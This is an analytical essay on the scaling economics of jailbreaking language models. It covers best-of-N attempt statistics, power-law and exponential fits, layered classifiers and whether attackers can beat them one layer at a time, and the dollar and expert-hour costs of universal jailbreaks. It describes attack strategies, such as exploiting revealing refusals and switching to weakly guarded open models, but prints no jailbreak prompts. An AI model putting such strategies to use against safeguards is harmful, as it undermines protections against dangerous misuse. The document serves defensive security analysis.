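The scaling experiments in the previous section changed the defence and measured how much more effort an attack then took. Most attackers face an existing defence and must decide how much effort to put into attacking it. Whether more effort is worthwhile depends on how much each extra attempt raises their chance of success.

In most research on this question, a *target* is one forbidden request put to one chatbot. The attacker repeatedly submits new versions of the request and breaks the target as soon as one reply gives the forbidden help.

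### The same chance every time

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For small $p$, this reaches one half after about $0.69/p$ attempts. Whenever the defender halves $p$, the attacker needs twice as many attempts and $\log_2(1/p)$ rises by one, so that quantity resembles a count of security bits:

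| Chance per attempt | $\log_2(1/p)$ | Attempts for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 7 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 69 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 693 |
| One in a million | 19.9 | 693,000 |
| $2^{-128}$ | 128 | $2.4 \times 10^{38}$ |

A cipher's designer can calculate the chance that a guessed key is right, but a chatbot's $p$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is measured by testing and applies only to the method of attack tested.

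The formula also assumes that the attempts differ. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Depth, Not Breadth* that their own experiments at first broke this assumption. They had sent the same text 100 times to a model set to give its most likely reply, so the 100 attempts amounted to little more than one. They fixed this by making the model choose its words partly at random, and ran everything again.

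### Targets of unequal difficulty

An average success rate per attempt can be very misleading if some requests are much harder to get through than others. Zhang and colleagues tested two defences of the same model with 100 attempts at each of 100 requests. The first defence stopped 99.8% of attempts and the second stopped 95.6%. If all requests had been equally hard, at least one attempt would have succeeded for about 18 requests against the first defence and 99 against the second. The actual numbers were 12 and 10. The second defence let far more attempts through, but nearly all of them were for the same few requests.

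To allow for such differences, let $p$ vary between targets. A common choice is the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, with density

$$f(p) = \frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where $B(\alpha,\beta)$ is the constant that makes the total probability 1. A target with chance $p$ survives $k$ attempts with probability $(1-p)^k$. Multiplying the density by this factor only changes the power of $(1-p)$ from $\beta-1$ to $\beta+k-1$, so the integral is another constant of the same kind. The share of targets still unbroken is therefore

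$$U(k) = \int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp = \frac{B(\alpha,\beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}$$

for large $k$, where $\Gamma$ is the extension of the factorial to fractions. After $k$ attempts, the attacker has broken nearly all targets whose $p$ is well above $1/k$ and few of those whose $p$ is well below it. The share of targets with $p$ below $1/k$ is roughly proportional to $(1/k)^\alpha$, which is where the power of $k$ comes from.

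With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 4$, the average chance per attempt is 9.1%. The table compares these targets with a set in which every target has exactly that chance:

| Attempts per target | Unbroken if all targets are alike | Unbroken if targets vary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 91% |
| 10 | 39% | 59% |
| 100 | 0.007% | 26% |
| 1,000 | practically none | 11% |
| 10,000 | practically none | 4% |

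An attacker who wants to break every target on a varied list faces steeply diminishing returns. In this example, halving the unbroken share takes nearly six times as many attempts. Each failure also suggests that the target is hard to break. After 100 failures on one target, the chance that the next attempt works falls from 9.1% to about 0.4%, so an attacker who doesn't mind which targets they break should move on to others much sooner.

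The argument also works for some distributions other than the Beta. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved that, leaving aside some technical conditions, a power law of this kind appears only if the density of $p$ behaves like a power of $p$ near zero. In data from several chatbots, the chance that every attempt at a given request failed decreased exponentially with the number of attempts, as the simple formula predicts. Attack success grew slowly only in the average over requests, because a few very hard requests dominated that average.

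### What repeated attempts achieved

The best-known measurements come from Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They sent up to 10,000 random variations of each of 159 harmful requests to eight language models. They got harmful answers to 89% of the requests from GPT-4o and 78% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Developers have since replaced both models several times, so the way success grew with the number of attempts is now more informative than the percentages themselves.

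On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time, and trying 100 variations of each request succeeded for 41% of them. If every request had been equally hard, that 41% would imply a success probability per attempt, $p$, of about 0.5%, and 1,000 attempts would have succeeded for more than 99% of requests. But 10,000 attempts succeeded for only 78%, less than double the rate at 100 attempts.

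For many of the models, the negative logarithm of the success rate fell roughly as a power of the number of attempts. When the success rate is high, this quantity nearly equals the share of requests that remain unbroken, so that share follows nearly the same power law. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted success at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. Llama 3 8B was an exception, because its resistance fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that every request to this model succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of extremely hard requests to slow the average decline in resistance.

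The attack stayed cheap despite diminishing returns. Hughes and colleagues spent $9 on a run against GPT-4o that tried each request up to 100 times and got the model to comply with half of the requests. Combining their method with another known attack cut the attempts needed to reach 74% success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6,000 to 274. Requests that were hard on one model tended to be hard on others, with rank correlations mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, so part of the protection came from the request rather than from a particular developer's work.

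The more attempts an attacker makes, the more likely it is that a harmless reply will be mistaken for a success. If an automated judge wrongly calls one harmless reply in 1,000 harmful, then after 1,000 attempts it will have wrongly counted 63% of the targets that never gave a harmful reply as broken. Hughes and colleagues reviewed apparent successes by hand to guard against this. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating unchanged requests had a 100% success rate under a check that only looked for phrases of refusal, but 50% when a language model assessed the content of the replies.

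### Predicting larger attacks from smaller ones

A developer can't afford to make thousands of attempts at every request before each release. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a shortcut called SABER. It works as follows:

1. The tester makes $n$ attempts at each request and counts the successes.
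2. They find the Beta distribution that best explains the counts, which gives an estimate of $\alpha$.
3. They multiply the share of requests still unbroken after $n$ attempts by $(n/N)^\alpha$ to predict the share unbroken after $N$.

SABER used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points across three attacks, two models and two judges. A simpler method, which assumed each request's observed success rate was exact, was wrong by 12 points. It treats a request that failed in all 100 attempts as impossible to break, even if each attempt has a one in 300 chance of succeeding. In one case, attackers broke 92.6% of requests to GPT-4.1-mini, while SABER predicted 89.4% and the simpler method predicted 77.2%.

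SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. In the three cases that Feng and colleagues report, it predicted that reaching 95% would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223. A small $\alpha$ is better for the defender because the share of unbroken requests then falls slowly. But $\alpha$ describes how difficulty varies across one list of requests under a given attack and judge, and a different list may have a different value.

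Extrapolating further is riskier. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) made 10,000 attempts per request on small open models and found that the exponent changed with the number of attempts. On one three-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Once the exponent passes 1, doubling the attempts more than halves the unbroken share. Hughes and colleagues had noticed a slight bend of this kind on GPT-4o.

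Biroli writes the chance that one attempt succeeds against a given target as $p = e^{-E}$, where $E$ is a *barrier* to the attack, and assumes that barriers follow a bell curve across targets. This puts fewer targets extremely close to $p = 0$ than a Beta distribution does, so the attacker's returns diminish less over long runs. When 100 attempts were used to predict the results of up to 10,000, Biroli's formula typically missed the share of unbroken targets by a factor of 1.2, while a Beta fit missed it by a factor of 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on another. A developer who relies on a fixed power law may therefore underestimate a very persistent attacker.

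### When growth turns exponential

If the attacker can make even the hardest targets slightly breakable, the diminishing returns eventually stop. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, give a short statistical account of this change. Each request or context has some probability of producing a safe reply. Let $e^{-\mu}$ be the highest value that this probability can approach, and let $\nu$ describe how rare the contexts near that value are. After many attempts, the unbroken share is roughly

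$$U(k) \approx C\,k^{-\nu}e^{-\mu k}$$

where $C$ is a constant. If some contexts are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, then $\mu = 0$ and only the power law remains, as with the Beta distribution. If even the safest context sometimes produces an unsafe reply, $\mu$ is above zero and the exponential factor eventually takes over. With $\mu = 0.001$, that factor is 0.90 after 100 attempts and 0.37 after 1,000, but only 0.00005 after 10,000. A tester who stopped at 100 attempts would see what looks like an ordinary power law.

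In the experiments, success grew slowly when the attacker repeated plain requests. When the attacker added text that an automated search had optimised to weaken the model's refusals, success grew exponentially on many of the models. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* reports similar trends for models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. On a stronger commercial model, which Halder and colleagues call GPT-Turbo-4.5, growth under attack stayed close to a power law.

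They also built a physics model that produces both kinds of growth, based on a *spin glass*, a system of many two-way switches with random rules about which of them should match. The arrangements that satisfy most of these rules form many separate clusters. Each arrangement stands for a possible reply, and the researchers label certain clusters unsafe. The attacker's added text acts like a magnetic field that pulls the switches towards the unsafe clusters. A weak field leaves some contexts almost perfectly safe, so $\mu$ stays at zero. A strong field gives every context a real chance of an unsafe reply. The model shows one way the statistical assumptions could arise, but the scaling formula doesn't depend on it, and real chatbots may behave this way for other reasons.

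Biroli suspects that the exponential growth comes from testing on a short list of requests. Any finite list has a request that is hardest to break. Once the attacker has probably broken all the others, the average success rate depends mainly on that request, whose chance of surviving falls exponentially with repeated attempts. In tests on random subsets of a 400-request list, larger subsets switched to exponential growth after more attempts, as this explanation predicts.

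However, Biroli tested independent random variations, and notes that the barrier model doesn't describe attacks that improve a text step by step, including the kind Halder and colleagues used. Repeating their experiment with much longer lists of requests would help to show what causes the change. If the change comes after more attempts whenever the list is longer, the list's length is causing it. If it comes after the same number of attempts, the attack has removed the nearly safe targets, and enough attempts will break the rest.

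### Attacks that learn from failure

Many attackers revise each attempt in the light of the last reply, so $p$ changes as they go. The compute needed for each attempt also differs from one attack to another. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, therefore plotted success against FLOPs for four types of attack and fitted saturating exponentials. A curve of this type has the form

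$$S(F) = S_{\max}\left(1-e^{-F/F_0}\right)$$

where $F$ is the attacker's compute, $S_{\max}$ is a ceiling and $F_0$ sets the scale. Each further $F_0$ of compute removes 63% of the remaining distance to the ceiling. An attacker therefore gets most of the benefit early, and beyond a few multiples of $F_0$ does better to change methods than to continue. The compute needed for even odds, which *Risk Under Pressure* compares across models, is a single point on a curve like this.

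Attacks that rewrite requests in ordinary language generally used compute most efficiently, and requests for misinformation got through more easily than others. *Fair ASR* (2026) objects that a FLOPs total combines resources with different practical limits, and that outsiders usually can't calculate it for closed models.

Attacks on more recent models also made most of their gains early. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used open models to attack three of Anthropic's models with 7,826 harmful requests. A method that explores a branching tree of rewritten requests got harmful replies from Opus 4.8 to 8.5% of the requests, from Fable 5 to 5.0% and from Fable 5.1 to 8.8%. A reply counted as harmful only if at least four of five judges from different companies agreed. Most successes came within the first one or two rounds of rewriting.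 The search went only three levels deep, so it can't show what thousands of further attempts would achieve.

### Attackers weaker than their targets

A language model that rewrites requests has to find arguments the target model will accept, which may be harder when the target is more capable. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) covers more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models. As the target's capability rose relative to the attacker's, the success rate fell along an S-shaped curve, dropping sharply once the target was more capable and staying at or below about 20% when the gap was large. If the pattern continues, writing jailbreaks by hand will get harder as models improve.

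This protection depends on the attacker having no access to a comparable model. A released model's capability is fixed, while attackers can switch to a better assistant whenever one appears. To maintain the gap, the defender must keep building stronger models and prevent attackers from using them. A cipher, by contrast, protects its user even from an attacker with much better computers. In the study, stronger attack methods and attackers trained for the task also shifted the curve in the attacker's favour.

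Franco's results fit a temporary advantage. The attacking models had only about 30 billion parameters but still succeeded on 5% to 9% of requests. Fable 5.1, the newest of the three targets, was the least robust overall. It also faced a newer attacking model than the others did, so its result could reflect a weaker defence or a smaller gap between attacker and target.

Attackers can also avoid having to match the defender's capabilities by using methods that require no intelligence, such as random variation. Franco tried six kinds of fixed disguise once on each request, and they worked on only 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts against Opus 4.8. If all requests were equally hard, that rate would give an attacker a 50% chance of at least one success after about 400 attempts. But the successes were probably concentrated on easy requests, and the study did not repeat the attempts to check.

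### What the defender would need

Diminishing returns help a defender only a little if attempts cost cents. The defender gets an advantage like a cipher's only if $p$ falls exponentially as defence spending rises. Suppose $p$ is one half at one unit of spending. If each further unit halves it, then at 30 units the attacker needs about 740 million attempts for even odds of success. If $p$ instead falls in inverse proportion to spending, the attacker needs about 42 attempts at 30 units, and the cost exponent is 1.

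None of these studies shows attack success falling exponentially as defence spending rises. Hughes, Feng, Halder, Wang and their colleagues measured success against existing models and did not raise defence spending step by step. The lower end of an S-shaped curve like the one in the capability-gap study can fall exponentially as the gap widens, but the gap measures capability rather than spending. If each equal gain in capability takes ten times as much training compute, success that falls exponentially with capability falls only as a power law in compute.

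Biroli comes closest, by comparing a model before and after its developer trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. For Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters, the average barrier rose from 0.72 to 4.40, which lowers $p$ for a typical request from about 49% to 1.2%, a gain of about five bits. An exponential defence would add the same number of bits each time the developer spent the same amount again, but the comparison has only two points and doesn't include training costs. Biroli also adjusted the strength of the attack separately for each model and relied mainly on a lenient judge. When people checked the replies from a smaller Qwen model that this judge had classified as harmful, they agreed with only 14% of the classifications.

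Raising the average barrier would also not be enough. Biroli points out that, for the same average, a wide spread of barriers leaves more targets unbroken by a very persistent attacker but makes a few easy to break. Those few are enough for attackers who will settle for any harmful answer, so a developer facing them needs $p$ to fall exponentially for every target and every practical method of attack. Adding safeguards one after another could achieve this if their miss rates multiplied.

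## Whether layers of safeguards multiply the attacker's cost

Companies that sell access to language models use other safeguards as well as training the model to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes refusal training, classifiers that check for forbidden content, and later reviews that detect and disrupt abuse. A classifier is usually a separate model that reads the request, the reply or the main model's internal activity, and can block the exchange.

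Adding layers of safeguards is the closest a chatbot's developer can come to lengthening a cryptographic key. Suppose each of $m$ layers misses a share $q$ of attacks, independently of the others. An attempt then gets past every layer with probability $q^m$, so an attacker needs about $1/q^m$ attempts for one success, while the defender's costs grow only in proportion to $m$.

An attacker who can defeat the layers one at a time needs only about $m/q$ attempts. For layers that each miss 1% of attacks, the difference soon becomes enormous:

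| Layers | Attempts if the attacker must beat all layers at once | Attempts if the attacker can beat them one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 300 |
| 4 | 100,000,000 | 400 |

To beat the layers one at a time, the attacker has to know which layer blocked an attempt and keep whatever got past one layer while working on the next. Refusals that reveal which layer blocked an attempt show the attacker partial progress, like the lock described earlier that displays how many bits of a guess are right. This helps the attacker much less if the change that gets an attempt past the second layer also makes the first layer block it.

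FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, showed in 2025 that a layered defence can fail this way. Conventional attacks never got past the filters in its experiment, but an attack that targeted the layers one by one succeeded 71% of the time in catastrophic-risk scenarios.

### What extra layers cost honest users

Anthropic reported in 2025 that its first classifiers added 23.7% to the computation for each query and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. If each further layer added the same amounts and independently missed 1% of attacks, going from two layers to three would increase total computation by 16% and multiply the attempts an attacker needs by 100, a cost exponent of about 31. Getting past twenty layers would be harder than guessing a 128-bit key. They would bring total computation to nearly six times that of an unguarded model and refuse about 7% of ordinary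 requests, which some developers might accept for the most dangerous topics.

Better engineering can also reduce these drawbacks. A version of Anthropic's classifiers from early 2026 refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refused fewer harmless ones. The main obstacle to cipher-like protection is therefore that the layers may not fail independently, rather than the drawbacks of adding them.

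### Layers that fail together

Suppose each layer still misses 1% of attacks, but a tenth of those are attacks that every layer misses. Then at least 0.1% of attacks get through, however many layers there are. With three layers, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts instead of a million, and a fourth layer makes almost no difference.

Layers can easily share blind spots, because a developer may train them all on the same harmful requests or build them from the same underlying model. The impossibility result of Ball and colleagues points to another shared weakness, since filters weaker than the main model may all miss a message that only the main model can decode.

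The available measurements mostly compare whole models, not layers within one system, but they show a lot of overlap. Hughes and colleagues found that much the same requests are hard on different models. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal* describes a jailbreak that took two or three hours to get working reliably on one model and then worked on three out of four leading models without adjustment. Someone else independently developed a jailbreak using similar techniques. If models from competing companies have this much in common, layers that a single company trains on the same data probably have more.

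Successive versions of a model can also share weaknesses. According to *Security Stress Test* (2026), a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Layers can also be less likely to fail together than they would be if their failures were independent. A disguise that hides a request from a filter must still leave it clear enough for the main model to answer, so getting past the filter makes it harder to get a useful answer from the model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) used at most one such disguise in each attack, because combining several tends to produce text that the model can't understand.

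Layers of safeguards are more likely to multiply an attacker's effort if each layer examines something different. For example, an attacker may persuade a model to write its answer in code, so that a filter on the answer misses the harmful content. But the model's private reasoning doesn't have to follow the user's instructions about style, so a monitor that reads the reasoning may still detect that content. Timm and colleagues recommend combining a reasoning monitor with filters on requests and replies and with classifiers that read the model's internal activity.

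### Hiding which layer refused

The simplest way to stop attackers from beating layers separately is to give the same refusal whichever layer blocked the request. Identical wording is not enough, because a filter that rejects a request before the model starts to answer refuses sooner than one that checks finished replies. A reply that stops halfway also shows that the request passed the first checks. To hide these differences, a service has to delay early refusals and hold back replies until it has checked them, which makes honest users wait too.

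Account bans limit the number of attempts and make each one more expensive. Suppose a new account costs $20 and the provider closes it after ten blocked requests. Each failed attempt then costs the attacker about $2, so 300 attempts cost $600 and a million cost $2 million. Charging for queries raises everyone's bill, but bans affect honest users only if the provider blocks them by mistake.

Mistaken blocks limit how strict a ban can be. A user who sends 1,000 harmless requests a month, each with a 0.5% chance of being blocked, has about a 3% chance of reaching ten blocks that month. If the chance per request is 0.05%, that falls to about one in six billion. These figures assume that mistakes are spread evenly across users, but a biologist whose work resembles a forbidden topic will be wrongly blocked far more often than the average user.

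A provider can also respond to suspicion more gradually. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to be more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, and to refuse more of their requests that have both harmless and harmful uses. An attacker's early failures can therefore make later attempts less likely to succeed. As with query limits, the protection depends on how hard it is to get new accounts.

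### What it costs to break deployed models

In July 2026 FAR.AI published a comparison of how much it costs to jailbreak leading commercial models. Timm and colleagues looked for *universal* jailbreaks, defined as those that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The five domains were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity.

They collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in over 100 million ways. From these they drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together 500 more. Testing each one on all 360 requests would have been too expensive, so they worked in stages:

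1. They tried each combination on eight requests per domain and kept it for a domain if at least four succeeded.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests and again kept those that succeeded at least half the time.
3. They ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the domain and counted as universal those that reached 75%.

Of the 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal in at least one domain against Grok 4.5, and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the tester's 500, 385 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini. None of the 1,500 was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts are probably too low, because the automated judges missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people also checked.

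The cost figures depend on how one counts. The headline figures divide total spending by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would spend to find one and confirm that it works reliably, allowing for near-duplicates:

| Model | Spending per jailbreak found | Finding and confirming one, outside biology | Finding and confirming one in biology |
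|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | $102 to $206 | Over $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | $307 to $581 | Over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The attacker's cost depends as much on the attacker's efficiency as on the method of counting. In chemistry, an attacker who tested every combination thoroughly would spend about $3,300 to break Gemini, but one who started with a quick trial on eight requests would spend $307.

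Timm and colleagues calculated the $14,200 figure by converting a statistical limit into dollars. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would. The figure is therefore neither a budget that the testers used up nor the price of a known attack, and it would have been about ten times higher if they had tested ten times as many combinations and found nothing. It also applies only to the kind of attack they tested, which excludes methods that revise an attack in response to the model's replies. They say these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models but cost much more to run.

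Expert-guided testing found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, though the newer model did no better in the other four domains. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that developers could fix every weakness found by the testing if they adopted defences their competitors already use.

Newer figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* use a less demanding definition of success. In a public contest that Gray Swan held from November 16 to 27, 2026, people tried to make 24 models misbehave. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If every attempt on a model had the same chance, an attacker would need about 230 attempts on GPT-6.1 Terra, or six on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. In Gray Swan's separate test of chemical-weapons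 safeguards, each attempt had a 1.4% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon.

### Expert hours

Skilled people with enough time can still jailbreak even the best-defended models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined. But the effort required is rising for some models. For biological misuse, finding a universal jailbreak took about 40 times as much expert time on one model as on another released six months earlier. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gives the times as seven hours for the newer model and ten minutes for the older one.

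Protection also varies within a single model. Davies, who leads the institute's team of attackers, reports a case in which it took five hours to get help with biological misuse and ten minutes to get other harmful content. Developers have concentrated on protecting the most dangerous topics, which an average over all topics would not show.

In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that Davies's team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, which summarises OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6, says the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. This was the model that later withstood all of FAR.AI's tests. OpenAI said it had reproduced and addressed the specific attacks reported.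 At an assumed $200 an hour, even seven hours of expert time would cost $1,400, about a tenth of FAR.AI's $14,200.

### One-off increases or a scaling advantage

A 40-fold increase in six months is impressive, but we can't calculate a cost exponent from it without knowing how much the developer's spending on safeguards rose. The exponent would be about 1.6 if spending rose tenfold over the same period, and 0.8 if it rose a hundredfold. The increase also comes from comparing only two models. The six hours reported in May 2026 is not evidence of another 40-fold rise, though that figure concerned a different kind of misuse.

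OpenAI's figures have the same limitation. On OpenAI's own collection of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of nearly five. If the improved model and the surrounding classifiers failed independently, attacks on the whole system would also become about five times as expensive. It is unknown whether another round of similar spending would bring another factor of five.

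Davies attributes improvements in resistance to jailbreaks to investment in safeguards, having found that differences in model capability account for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Timm and colleagues likewise think the strongest systems they tested reflect more than a year of work on layered defences. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, has studied attacks on machine learning for a decade. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, he was fairly pessimistic about effective defences until recently but is now more hopeful.

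To test whether layers multiply the attacker's cost, researchers would have to add them to a single system one at a time and let attackers adapt to each version. If the layers multiplied the cost, each new one would raise it by about the same factor. If each layer only added the same amount, the second would double the cost, the third would raise it by half, and the fourth by a third.

### When AI does the searching

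The expert hours needed for an attack can fall even if the safeguards stay the same. Davies's team already uses software that sends a model thousands of prompts, and in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once software can search for jailbreaks, the price of an attack depends on computation and access to the model, not on an expert's wages. A novice who can pay a small fee and wait may then be able to break a safeguard that took an expert seven hours.

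Defenders can automate the same work. OpenAI used its latest automated attackers to test GPT-6 Astra and checked that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer worked. The developer also has the advantage of seeing which layers block an attempt, and it won't ban its own testers. In the example with three layers, it needs about 300 attempts to find a way through, while an outsider who sees only the same refusal every time needs a million. However, an attacker needs only one weakness, so the developer has to find and fix nearly all of them.

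### One jailbreak, many users

A universal jailbreak is more like a flaw in a cipher's design than like a stolen key. A key opens one user's messages, so an attacker has to repeat the search for every key, whereas a universal jailbreak works on many requests and for anyone who has it. If it costs $14,200 to find and 1,000 people share it, the cost is $14.20 per person.

How many times a jailbreak can be used depends on how soon the developer finds out about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. Publishing a jailbreak lets more people use it, but also gets it fixed sooner. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of well-known prompts to work poorly because of such fixes, so they rebuilt the underlying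 techniques in new forms. An attacker who does the same doesn't have to start from scratch after each fix.

A single jailbreak can also do the defender serious harm. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and the US government restricted it soon afterwards because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Anthropic restored access worldwide on July 1, after addressing the problem.

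The price of finding a jailbreak is therefore a poor measure of the harm it can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed rating jailbreaks by the capabilities they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

### When a finite price is enough

A breakable safeguard can be enough if breaking it costs more than the attacker stands to gain. Schneier's *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* makes a related argument about surveillance. An agency that can read encrypted traffic directly can collect everyone's messages, but hacking computers takes time and expertise for each target. The National Security Agency could hack almost any target but lacks the resources to hack them all, so the essay argues that the real purpose of strong cryptography is to force such agencies to prioritise.

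Raff and colleagues apply similar reasoning to companies that might buy a more robust model. Suppose a company's model is right on 95% of ordinary inputs, 1% of all inputs are attacks, and every attack succeeds. If a successful attack costs the company no more than an ordinary mistake, a robust model is worthwhile only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%. So the company can give up less than one percentage point of accuracy, before paying for robust training, which can need 100 to over 1,000 times the usual computation. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should instead change the system around the model so that attacks are less likely or do less damage.

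The answer changes if successful attacks do much more harm than ordinary mistakes. When a bank wrongly approves a loan to an honest customer, it may recover the money through the courts, but a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, but each successful attack does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, then by the same calculation the company could give up about 8.6 percentage points of accuracy. By this argument, the possible damage from help with biological weapons is large enough to justify strong safeguards even if attacks are extremely rare.

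The price that deters an attacker also depends on who they are. A charge of $14,200 would stop most people who are just curious, but not a well-funded criminal group or a government. An attacker who can pay once and reuse the jailbreak on thousands of requests also has less need to prioritise. Developers can try to outbid these attackers for jailbreaks. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes OpenAI's offer of $25,000 for the first prompt that could get GPT-5.5 to answer a full set of five dangerous biology questions. The offer was open only to approved researchers, but it gave them a legal way to make money by reporting a jailbreak instead of selling it.

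### The cheapest route

Determined attackers can avoid the strongest safeguards by switching models. Someone whom Claude Fable 5 refuses can try Grok 4.5, for which FAR.AI spent $58 finding a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore argues that overall security depends greatly on the least secure models an attacker can reach. If all the models can provide the same dangerous help, making the best-defended one a hundred times harder to break won't stop this attacker.

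Models with openly available weights are often even easier to misuse. Davies found them about 15 times easier to jailbreak than models that stay on a company's servers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the surrounding filters, and no one can ban them or withdraw their copy. F5's *Capability is closing the open-closed gap* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open models have been about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026. For many kinds of harmful help, safeguards on closed models may therefore delay attackers by only a few months.

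The open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows how easy such a route can be. In FAR.AI's tests, attackers with little skill got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy to write many of the harmful requests for their study, along with sample answers for the judges.
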